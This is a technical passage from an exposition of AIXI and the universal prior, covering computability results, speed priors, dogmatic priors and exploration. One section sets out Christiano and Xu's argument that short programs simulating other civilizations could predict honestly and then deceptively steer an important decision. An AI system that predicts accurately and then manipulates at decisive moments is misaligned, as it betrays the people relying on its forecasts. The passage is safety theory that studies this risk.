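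The next level has two alternating quantifiers. A program prints infinitely many symbols if for every number $n$ there is a time by which it has printed $n$ symbols, so whether it does is a $\Pi_2$ question. $\Sigma_2$ questions have the quantifiers in the opposite order, and $\Delta_2$ contains the questions that can be written in both forms. These are the limit-computable questions, which a program can answer by making guesses that eventually stop changing. For the halting question, a program can guess "no" until the program in question halts, then switch to "yes". The guess changes at most once, but there is no general way to tell whether the change is still to come. $\Delta_3$ contains the questions that would be limit computable for a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question, and $\Delta_4$ requires a stronger oracle.

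A problem is hard for a class if a program can translate every question in that class into an instance of that problem. If a policy is $\Sigma_1$-hard, for example, anyone who could look up its actions could solve the halting problem.

Whether the universal prior gives a sequence a probability above $q$ is a $\Sigma_1$ question, and the corresponding question about its predictions is $\Delta_2$. The table below gives Leike and Hutter's results for agents, where near-optimal means within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value. The hardness results apply to specially chosen universal machines.

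| Agent | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its world, which is computable and never ends | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| AIXI, recursive value | $\Delta_3$, $\Sigma_1$-hard | $\Delta_2$, $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value, finite life | $\Delta_3$, $\Sigma_1$-hard | $\Delta_2$, $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite horizon | $\Delta_4$, $\Pi_2$-hard | $\Delta_3$, $\Pi_2$-hard |

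AIXI is uncomputable because of its universal prior, not because of planning. As the first row shows, with a computable discount, a program can plan nearly perfectly in a known world by looking far enough ahead, however long that takes.

Exact optimality is a level harder than near-optimality because of ties. If two actions have the same value, a program's estimates of the two values converge, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so the choice never settles. An agent that accepts a small loss can wait to switch until the other action is ahead by a fixed margin, and because the estimates converge, it will switch only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter note that the tolerated loss may shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent gives up little by accepting near-optimality.

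Exact AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. The proof uses a diagonal argument to construct an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after the agent first does something else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI's prior would give it some positive weight $w$. AIXI learns to predict the rewards from its own behaviour, so its expected reward would fall towards 0. But doing something else would always have an expected reward of at least $w$, so AIXI would eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

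Near-optimal versions of AIXI can also be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives weight 1/2 to a special world and 1/8 to the ordinary universal mixture. The special world behaves like the ordinary mixture until a signal containing a number $n$ appears. After that, the safe action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The risky action gives a reward of 1 forever if the $n$th program halts, and otherwise the world ends. If the program halts, the risky action leads by $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac12)=\tfrac14$ in the special world, after weighting, and the ordinary mixture can reduce this lead by at most 1/8. If the program runs forever, the safe action leads by at least 1/8 for the same reason. An agent within 1/9 of the best value must therefore choose correctly every time, so its choices would solve the halting problem.

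### Is AIXI limit computable?

Leike and Hutter state in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), and again in the abstract of their 2017 paper, that AIXI is not limit computable. Their results support this claim under some definitions of value but not others.

The iterative value counts the total reward only in histories that last until a final step $m$, then lets $m$ grow. Hutter's one-line equation has this form for a fixed $m$, so a program that stops before step $m$ contributes nothing to it, even if it has already produced rewards. The recursive value counts each reward when it arrives, whether or not the world continues.

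Suppose an agent can choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, and one that gives a reward of 0.01 and lets the world continue forever without further reward. An agent using the recursive value takes the 1, but an agent using the iterative value takes the 0.01 because it ignores every future in which the world ends. Leike and Hutter conclude that the iterative definition does not maximize expected reward when a world may end.

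The iterative value is also harder to compute than the recursive value. Rewards are never negative, so the recursive total can only rise as the calculation includes more steps, and a program can approximate it from below. This need not hold for general utility functions. The iterative total can fall again when a world turns out to end, so computing it correctly requires knowing which worlds last forever, which is a $\Pi_2$ question. The same problem arises when programs that eventually stop are removed from Solomonoff's prior, and on some universal machines the resulting prior is not limit computable.

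In 2015, Leike and Hutter treated the iterative value as the standard definition. With an infinite horizon and a suitable universal machine, iterative AIXI is $\Pi_2$-hard and therefore not limit computable. Near-optimal versions are not limit computable either. The same paper introduced the recursive value as a remedy, and in 2017 Leike and Hutter restated their main results in terms of it. Their table places exact recursive AIXI in $\Delta_3$ and shows only that it can be $\Sigma_1$-hard. The halting problem is also $\Sigma_1$-hard, yet it is limit computable, so these bounds leave open whether exact recursive AIXI is limit computable. They do prove that near-optimal versions of recursive AIXI are limit computable. They also prove $\Pi_2$-hardness for a recursive agent, but that agent is optimal in a specially built environment instead of under the universal mixture.

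Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. This requirement is weak because nobody knows how long a limit-computable agent must run before it gives a good answer.

### Limits on length and time

Hutter's own response to uncomputability was AIXItl, an agent that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps before every action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will obtain. A program with an inflated estimate could be chosen over a better one, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their value under the universal mixture. Then, for each action, it follows the program with the highest estimate. AIXItl can use the mixture as its standard, even though the mixture is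 uncomputable, because a proof can establish a fact about a number that no program can calculate.

AIXItl is computable, but its guarantee covers only programs that come with a short enough proof, no matter how well other programs perform. The time per action also grows roughly as $t\cdot2^l$, and a length limit of $l = 100$ bits allows about $10^{30}$ programs.

For prediction alone, a simpler cut-off works without any proofs. A commenter on Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, suggested one version that gives equal weight to all $N$-bit programs and stops each after $T$ steps. A $K$-bit program can be padded to $N$ bits in $2^{N-K}$ ways, so its copies have a combined weight of $2^{-K}$. The dominance proof then applies as before, and the total excess loss compared with that program is at most $K\ln2$ nats. The guarantee no longer covers programs that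 are longer than $N$ bits or need more than $T$ steps.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual penalty. In one common form, a program of $\ell$ bits that needs $t$ steps to print the data gets the weight

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}=2^{-(\ell+\log_2 t)},$$

so doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit. Compare a 60-bit program that runs for $10^{18}$ steps with a 100-bit program that runs for 1,000. The universal prior gives the shorter program about a trillion times as much weight. The speed prior gives the faster one about 900 times as much.

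The penalty makes the prior computable. The total of $2^{-\ell}$ over all programs that print the data is at most 1, so those that need more than $T$ steps add at most $1/T$ to the probability. Running the programs for $T$ steps therefore gives the answer to within $1/T$. The loss bound also changes. If an $\ell$-bit program prints the first $n$ symbols of a sequence in $t(n)$ steps, the speed prior's total log loss on them is at most

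$$\ell\ln2+\ln t(n).$$

If $t(n)=n^2$, the time penalty adds only 27.6 nats over a million symbols. If $t(n)=2^n$, it adds 0.69 nats per symbol, the same loss as coin flipping, so the guarantee is empty. The speed prior gives up the ability to learn worlds that take a very long time to compute.

The diagonal argument also applies to the speed prior, which learns every sequence that a program can produce in polynomial time, meaning that $t(n)$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. If the speed prior itself ran in polynomial time, so would the program that generates a sequence to defeat it. The prior would then have to learn a sequence on which it does no better than chance, so it can't run in polynomial time. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) proved this for a variant of Schmidhuber's prior in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. They also proved that the variant predicts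 well whenever a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time. Their method of computing it takes doubly exponential time, roughly $2^{2^n}$ steps. Limiting the class of worlds makes the predictor computable, but it must still use more computation than the worlds it can learn.

### Could short programs manipulate the predictions?

Ignoring running time may also make the universal prior dangerous to use. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the prior is "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops his argument in more detail.

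Suppose we use the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and picks out the typing. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. The third program needs far more computation, but the prior depends only on its length. If the other universe has simple laws, the program may be short, because the detail comes from evolution and history within the simulation. The inhabitants of that universe could then decide what the program outputs.

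Xu argues that some short programs produce universes with intelligent life, and that some of the inhabitants would work out that people elsewhere make decisions using the universal prior and would want to influence those decisions. They would find a place in their own universe that a short program would read as its output, and write accurate predictions there so that their program keeps its weight. When an important decision came, they would write whatever prediction served their purposes.

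Xu gives rough estimates for this. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, he guesses that 16 bytes might be enough to specify the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading the output. His range for such universes is 10 to 1,000 bytes. He estimates that the observations before an important decision would take up a million bytes or more, so even 1,000 bytes would be a small part of any program that fits them. The inhabitants can also gain the equivalent of 30 to 40 bits by targeting only the one in a million to one in a billion users of the prior whose universal machine favours them, and only the one in a thousand decisions that matter. These are guesses about civilizations nobody has observed, and the starting pattern is the most doubtful. The smallest self-replicating pattern that Xu cites has 12 cells, but it belongs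 to a variant of the game, and self-replication is much simpler than intelligence.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes a civilization whose inhabitants simulate histories to learn who uses such predictors and for which decisions. This research could take a billion billion years of effort and still use only a tiny fraction of their resources.

The bound on prediction errors limits the total error but not when errors occur, so it does not refute the argument. A program can predict perfectly for a century and then be wrong once, when someone is making an irreversible decision. The bound does limit the damage at any one step. If manipulative programs hold 10 per cent of the weight, they can shift a probability by at most 10 percentage points, and they lose weight as soon as the data contradict them.

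Xu argues that a program can predict honestly and then cheat without anyone writing the cheating into it. The short program runs a universe, and the cheating follows from the reasoning of that universe's inhabitants. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. Xu also argues that simulators with different aims may not cancel each other out. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision.

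### The dispute over complexity

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because a program that simulates us inside another universe looked strictly longer than a program for our universe alone. The simulating program has to specify the other universe and still point to our planet.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that the simulation need not be more complex than the original. Suppose both universes have the same laws $P$ but different starting conditions, $I_{\text{ours}}$ and $I_{\text{theirs}}$. The two descriptions then have the lengths

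$$K(P)+K(I_{\text{ours}}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to our planet}\mid\ldots)$$

$$K(P)+K(I_{\text{theirs}}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the simulation}\mid\ldots).$$

The second line has no term for the simulating civilization or its computers because they arise when the program runs the laws forward. Dai adds that such a civilization could run a trillion simulations of us, which together would greatly outweigh the original. But picking out one simulation among a trillion generally takes about 40 more bits, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion of them. Wyeth also says in the comments that a trillion simulations do not multiply the weight by a trillion.

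Wyeth later changed his mind in part, which he credits to conversations at a conference, above all with Sam Eisenstat. He now thinks the question is whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to describe than a pointer to one observer in ours. The universal prior doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to an intelligent being. They could equally come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so a program that models our universe directly needs extra bits to locate the observer. The simulators care only about decision makers, so their program doesn't have to encode most of that information. Wyeth does not know which description is shorter, and neither he nor Dai calculates the lengths.

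Wyeth lists further obstacles. Life in the simulators' universe has to evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. The simulators must have a lot of computing power, care about universes they can never visit, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators whom they can hardly predict. The people who use the prior must also be able to work out what the simulators want. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

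The simulators' programs also lose weight over time, because each important moment that passes without interference counts against the programs that predicted it then. Dai answers that the simulators can abandon old simulations and start new ones from the current state of our world. This may slow the loss but can't prevent it. All programs together have a total weight of at most 1, so the combined weight of those that first go wrong after step $n$ must shrink to zero as $n$ grows, while a program that always predicts correctly keeps its weight. As with the sunrise, however, the decline can be extremely slow, and interference stays most probable at moments with short descriptions.

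A speed prior weakens the argument less than one might expect. If the simulators' universe takes $10^{20}$ times as many steps as a direct simulation of ours, its program loses about 66 bits relative to the direct one. Xu thinks this might be enough to make such programs unimportant, but allows that a universe with very fast inhabitants could still dominate. He also reports AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's objection that a program that is fast overall may find and run another program not optimized for speed, which leaves room for computation that serves other ends.

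A review published under Xu's post denies that the key premise is a prior that ignores running time. The reviewer says the argument needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning power to estimate what simulators in other universes would want. An agent could make such estimates without simulating anything in full. A time penalty also counts against the honest hypothesis, because a complete simulation of our own universe is extraordinarily slow. A commenter under Wyeth's post points out that a strict time limit would usually exclude it. The predictor would then have to rely on some faster program that fits the data, and the error bound alone can't guarantee that this program will stay accurate when a decision matters.

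## Does a universal prior make the agent act well?

An agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes, whereas a predictor can test all its hypotheses at every step because the next symbol arrives whatever it guessed. Suppose an agent has two buttons. The first gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and the agent has never pressed the second. It assigns probability 0.9 to a world where pressing the second button ends all reward forever, and 0.1 to one where that button gives a reward of 1 at every step. The second button's expected reward is therefore 0.1 per step, so the agent keeps pressing the first. The first button works the same way in both worlds, so pressing it never changes their probabilities. If the second world is the true one, the agent predicts everything it sees correctly but gets only half the reward it could.

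### What the agent learns

The guarantee that carries over from prediction is on-policy value convergence. Hutter proved a version of it in 2005, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use it to mark the limit of what AIXI learns. If the true environment $\mu$ has positive prior weight and the agent follows a policy $\pi$, then with probability 1

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

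The proof reduces the problem to prediction. Once we fix $\pi$, only the percepts need predicting, and $\xi$ dominates $\mu$ on them with the constant $w(\mu)$. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that the agent's beliefs about the whole future merge with the truth. Values lie between 0 and 1, so if two beliefs differ by at most $\delta$ on every event, the values of $\pi$ under them also differ by at most $\delta$. As with prediction, the result holds for any mixture that contains the truth.

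The same policy $\pi$ appears in both terms, so the theorem doesn't cover policies that the agent doesn't follow. In the two-button example, the agent correctly estimates the value of its own policy as 0.5, but the best value that any policy can achieve in $\mu$, written $V_\mu^*$, is 1.

Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, and Leike and Hutter showed how badly it can fail when the prior is unlucky. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) still claims, incorrectly, that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives nonzero prior probability.

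### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, for example "always do nothing". They then define an environment $\nu$ that produces the same percepts as $\xi$ for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. After the first different action, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. A program can run $\pi$ to check each action and can approximate $\xi$ from below, so $\nu$ is lower semicomputable and belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. The agent's new belief is

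$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Every environment in the class still has positive weight, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture too. Leike and Hutter call the underlying prior dogmatic, because the agent keeps following $\pi$ to avoid the penalty for deviating in $\nu$.

If $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threatening environment starts with a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture with 0.05, a ratio of ten to one. While the agent follows $\pi$, both give the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can change the ratio. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights are $1/1.1\approx0.909$ and 0.091 at every step.

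Now compare the agent's options after any such history $h$. If it continues with $\pi$, both parts predict the same rewards, so the value is $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. If it does anything else, it gets 0 in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so the value is at most

$$0.909\times0+0.091\times1=0.091 .$$

Whenever the ordinary mixture expects $\pi$ to be worth more than 0.1, the action that $\pi$ recommends is therefore the only optimal one. The agent breaks away only when its prospects under $\pi$ are so poor that it has little to lose. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it more obedient:

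| $\varepsilon$ | Weight of the threatening environment | Value of deviating, at most | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the rigged one | Extra log loss for a predictor, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 | 3.0 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 | 5.3 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 | 7.6 nats |

The last column gives the usual dominance bound, $\ln(2/\varepsilon)$, on the extra log loss of a predictor that switches from $\xi$ to $\xi'$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about the loss from guessing four or five coin flips, but the same change can deprive an agent of nearly all the reward it could have had.

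The interpreters between the two machines can also be short. Leike and Hutter calculate that a rigged machine with $\varepsilon=0.1$ needs about 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. To run the rigged machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs enough bits to describe itself, the policy $\pi$ and the number $\varepsilon$. That description is long if $\pi$ is complicated, but the policy "always do nothing" has a very short program.

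Leike and Hutter can make AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$ as closely as they like by choosing $\varepsilon$ small enough. Discounting makes this possible. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first 459 steps account for 99 per cent of the total discount weight, and there are only finitely many histories of that length. The ordinary mixture gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them, so $\varepsilon$ can be set below all these values. AIXI then copies $\pi$ for 459 steps, and its value at the start differs from that of $\pi$ by at most 0.01 in every environment, computable or not.

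A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even on simple tasks. Suppose the agent has to predict a sequence and gets a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. An AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ averages a reward of one third per bit, while random guessing averages one half. By on-policy convergence, this agent comes to expect, correctly, that most of its guesses will be wrong, but it makes them anyway because it believes that a right answer at the wrong moment would end all future reward. This belief would not deter an agent that cares only about the next reward. Similarly, a dogmatic prior can keep an agent playing a poor slot machine for as long as that machine pays something.

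The agent can fail this way even when the true world is harmless. In the prediction task, the agent could change its guesses at any time without penalty. The problem arises because the hypothesis class contains worlds where one mistake is fatal, and the prior can give those worlds large weights. Leike and Hutter note that the problem affects Bayesian agents in general, so replacing the universal class with a smaller one doesn't help if the smaller class contains similar threats. As an exception, they mention that a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally if every environment in the class lets it get from any state to any other and its effective horizon grows without limit.

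### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Before these results, one could still defend AIXI as Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Any policy that improved on AIXI in this way would have a higher average under $\xi$, but AIXI already has the highest average.

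Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose, to the contrary, that a rival policy is never worse than some policy $\pi$ in any environment and is better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history $h'$ that both can reach. A computable environment can replay the percepts of $h'$ and then give reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption.

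Leike and Hutter call such worlds "buddy environments". For any policy and any rival, there is a buddy environment where the policy earns more reward than the rival. The program only has to store one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't. It also needs only finitely many states, so every policy is Pareto optimal in much smaller classes of environments too. An agent that always does nothing is Pareto optimal, and so is one that minimizes its reward.

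*Quantum AIXI* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's merits. It also calls AIXI self-optimizing, which means that its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. Hutter proved this only for classes in which some policy can achieve it. The class of all computable environments is not one of them, because it contains both versions of the heaven-and-hell world and no single first move is right in both.

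### Intelligence relative to a machine

The remaining claim is that AIXI is best on average. Legg and Hutter built their measure of intelligence on this average in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so they added up its values in all of them, using the universal weights:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi .$$

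Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value before any history. The sum equals the value of $\pi$ under the mixture $\xi$, which is the quantity AIXI maximizes. Genewein and colleagues mean AIXI's top score on this scale when they credit it with the highest expected reward. That score is below 1 because some environments never give any reward, and the lowest score is above 0 because others always give the maximum reward.

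AIXI gets the top score only if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter change one machine and keep the other fixed to show what can happen when the two differ.

First, we can keep the agent fixed and change the measure used to score it. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other first action. If we give this environment a weight of 0.999 and spread the remaining 0.001 over the ordinary mixture, the result is still a universal mixture. The score now depends almost entirely on the first action, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

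We can also keep the measure fixed and change the agent. Storing the first few hundred actions of a perfect reward-minimizer in a table gives a computable policy that scores near the bottom of the scale. An AIXI whose prior is dogmatic about this policy gets almost the lowest possible score. Conversely, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", and any margin, there is a universal machine whose measure scores the policy within that margin of the maximum. For agents with a fixed last step, Leike and Hutter even construct a universal prior under which all policies tie. They conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the machine, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

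Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the ranking of agents could depend on the choice of universal machine. They thought the invariance theorem gives some protection, since changing the machine changes each environment's weight by at most a constant factor. This protects much less than it does in prediction, where a constant factor adds only a fixed amount to the total loss. When agents are ranked, the weights multiply scores between 0 and 1, and a factor of 1,000 is enough to reverse the order.

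*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any environment, we can choose a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) estimates that even with a reasonable machine, environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine nearly all of the score, although almost all environments are more complex.

The practical evidence is thin but mildly encouraging. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a working test that uses random programs from a very simple programming language as environments. The paper calls dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. The first language tried gave sensible results, and small changes to it made no qualitative difference, though the paper acknowledges that this is a single data point. The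 test also ranked only agents simple enough to run, so it is weak evidence about whether AIXI itself would be dogmatic under that language.

### The search for a natural machine

All these counterexamples use machines designed to make the agent act badly. We could exclude such machines if we could define what makes a machine natural. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols a machine may have. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reduces the choice of machine to the choice of a code for writing programs, arguing that people may agree more easily on a natural code. It still considers the problem unsolved.

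In the most ambitious attempt, *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to assign probabilities to the machines themselves, starting from the observation that rigged machines are hard to imitate. For example, a machine could be rigged to print a file of a million random bits when it runs the program "0". It would need only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine would need about a million bits to imitate the rigged one.

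Müller therefore let universal machines simulate one another at random. After a machine reads one bit, it processes the remaining input as a different machine would. Random bits thus produce a random walk among machines, which Müller restricted to universal ones. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would be natural weights, and the rigged machines would have small ones.

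He proved that no such shares exist. His counterexample is an endless chain of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3,\ldots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ random bits and turns into $M_{i+1}$ unless all of them are zeros. The probability of staying on the chain forever is

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots\approx0.29 .$$

The walk can therefore drift away and never return, and the long-run share of time it spends at any one machine is zero. Some smaller collections of machines do have stable shares. In one, a particular input string resets every machine to the same fixed machine. But somebody has to choose that string and that machine, so the result is still arbitrary.

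Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If we relabel the outputs of any collection of machines by a computable rule, such as swapping zeros and ones, the relabelled machines imitate one another just as the originals did. A method that looks only at imitation therefore cannot favor either collection. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His argument is strongest against methods like his own, which look only at imitation. A rule such as "use the machine with the fewest states" breaks the symmetry but relies on a convention for describing machines and reading their output, and Müller would ask why we should prefer that convention.

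A more modest proposal is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The restriction also wouldn't exclude dogmatism about simple policies, since "always do nothing" and $\varepsilon=0.1$ both have short descriptions.

For AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on program length and computation time, even the way we describe the machine can matter. Suppose the machine spends some time before each output searching for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like the ordinary one. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't prove that any program avoids overestimating. It therefore rejects every program,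 so it has no estimates to act on.

### Is it a mistake not to explore?

Wyeth, who defends AIXI as a basis for research on agents, considers these results natural and doesn't see them as an obstacle to the theory. In his view, the choice of machine encodes knowledge because some ideas are simpler in one language than in another, so a universal prior is not a neutral statement of ignorance. An agent that declines to explore because it judges the risk too high is acting sensibly given its beliefs. It also still learns to predict the results of its actions, so people can correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable history of actions and percepts instead of leaving it to find out for itself.

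This is partly right. If an agent has good reason to assign probability 0.909 to a world where disobedience is fatal, it should obey, and a rule that forced it to experiment would be bad. Leike and Hutter's results show that universality alone doesn't prevent AIXI from misbehaving. They don't show that it would misbehave under an ordinary programming language. They also aren't evidence that some other agent would do better everywhere, because the heaven-and-hell case shows that no agent can be safe in every computable world.

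However, Wyeth's defence gives up the claim that made the universal prior attractive. A predictor with a universal prior can start with false "knowledge" and will unlearn it with a bounded total loss, but an agent may keep it forever. If the agent acts well, it does so because of whatever made its prior sensible, and a sensible prior over a much smaller class might work just as well.

The appeal to caution also covers only some cases. The dogmatic prior can make an agent follow any computable policy with a high enough expected reward, including a reckless one. The agent may then take one dangerous action after another because it believes that stopping would be worse.

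Giving the agent a history helps with the simplest threats. If a teacher chooses the agent's actions, deviates from $\pi$ once and receives any reward above 0, the weight of the threatening environment in Leike and Hutter's construction drops from 0.909 to zero. But a different prior could favor an environment that punishes deviations only after the lesson ends, and the lesson would provide no evidence against that environment. Other errors involve actions that no teacher would demonstrate. Suppose the prior gives a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that destroying the sun brings enormous rewards. No safe lesson could distinguish that world from the real one.

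## Can exploration replace the universal prior?

A Bayesian agent can keep a false belief forever if the belief concerns actions it never takes. One remedy is to make the agent try those actions. Several agents that explore in this way eventually act almost optimally in every computable world, even with priors that would have misled AIXI, and one of them has no model of the world. However, they still need the truth to be among their hypotheses, and exploration can destroy the agent.

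### What "eventually optimal" means

The guarantees concern the gap between the best value that any policy could achieve from now on and the value of the agent's own policy $\pi$:

$$\Delta_t=V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them, $\Delta_t$ tends to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of $\Delta_t$ over all steps so far tends to zero with probability 1. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to zero. Leike also uses optimality in mean, which requires the expected value of $\Delta_t$ to tend to zero. This allows serious mistakes forever if their probability at each step tends to zero. Strong optimality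 implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

In these definitions, the agent produces its own history, whereas a self-optimizing policy must approach the optimal value on histories produced by another policy. AIXI is self-optimizing in every class of environments where some policy is. It can therefore learn from a sufficiently varied history, but it may never produce one on its own.

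### Why AIXI stops exploring

Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. In Leike's version of the proof, the environment $\mu$ offers a safe action that gives reward 1/2 at every step and an exploratory action that starts a long stretch without reward. A stretch that starts at step $t$ lasts so long that at most a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's discounted future lies beyond it, so the agent's value at step $t$ is at most $1/t$.

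Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in this world. By on-policy value convergence, its estimate of its own value would approach the true value, which is close to zero whenever it explores. But the world is deterministic, so its weight never drops below the prior weight $w(\mu)$, and the safe action is always worth 1/2 there. AIXI's estimate is therefore always at least $w(\mu)/2$. This is a contradiction, so AIXI stops exploring after some step $t_0$.

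A second world is identical up to $t_0$, but after that the exploratory action always gives a reward of 1. AIXI behaves as it did in the first world, so it gets 1/2 per step when it could get 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". Unlike the dogmatic prior, it doesn't require a specially chosen universal machine, since for every universal prior there is a world where AIXI stops exploring too early.

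Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with numbers. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the possibility that this step never comes, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each $i=0,1,2,\ldots$ With $\gamma=0.9$, trying the second action at step 0 has an expected value of 0.5875, which beats the 0.5 from never trying it. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most

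$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac1{103}\times1\approx0.455,$$

so the agent never tries again. If the payments start at step 101, it never finds out.

### Why exploration has to be random

Exploring on a fixed schedule isn't enough for strong asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In their proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the discount weight. If a policy chose "down" 29 times in a row infinitely often, it would lose at least 1/8 in value each time, and its gap from the optimal value would not tend to zero. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop making such runs after some step $T$.

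A second environment is identical until step $T$. After that, the 29th consecutive "down" and every later "down" earn a reward of 1. Always going down from then on is worth $0.99^{28}\approx0.75$, but the policy never goes down 29 times in a row, and its value stays at or below 0.5.

The same paper contains two further negative results. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because a computable environment can predict each of its actions and reward only the other action. With discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. An agent with this discount looks further ahead as it ages, so each of its tests has to last for a fixed fraction of its life so far.

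Random exploration gets around the first theorem because a policy's value is an average over its random choices. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ loses less and less expected reward by doing so, but never stops exploring, because the sum of these probabilities is infinite. It may still fail to learn about a feature that is rarely visible. If the feature is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to just 1, and the agent has about a 29 per cent chance of never exploring at any of them.

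### Three agents that keep exploring

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced, is one of three agents that use information or chance to decide when to explore. It combines AIXI with an agent that seeks knowledge. BayesExp calculates how much it could expect to learn within its effective horizon, measured by how far its beliefs would move. If this expected gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, it follows the most informative policy for a whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. When the prior has finite entropy, meaning the agent starts with finite uncertainty, the amount it can learn is limited, so exploration becomes rare.

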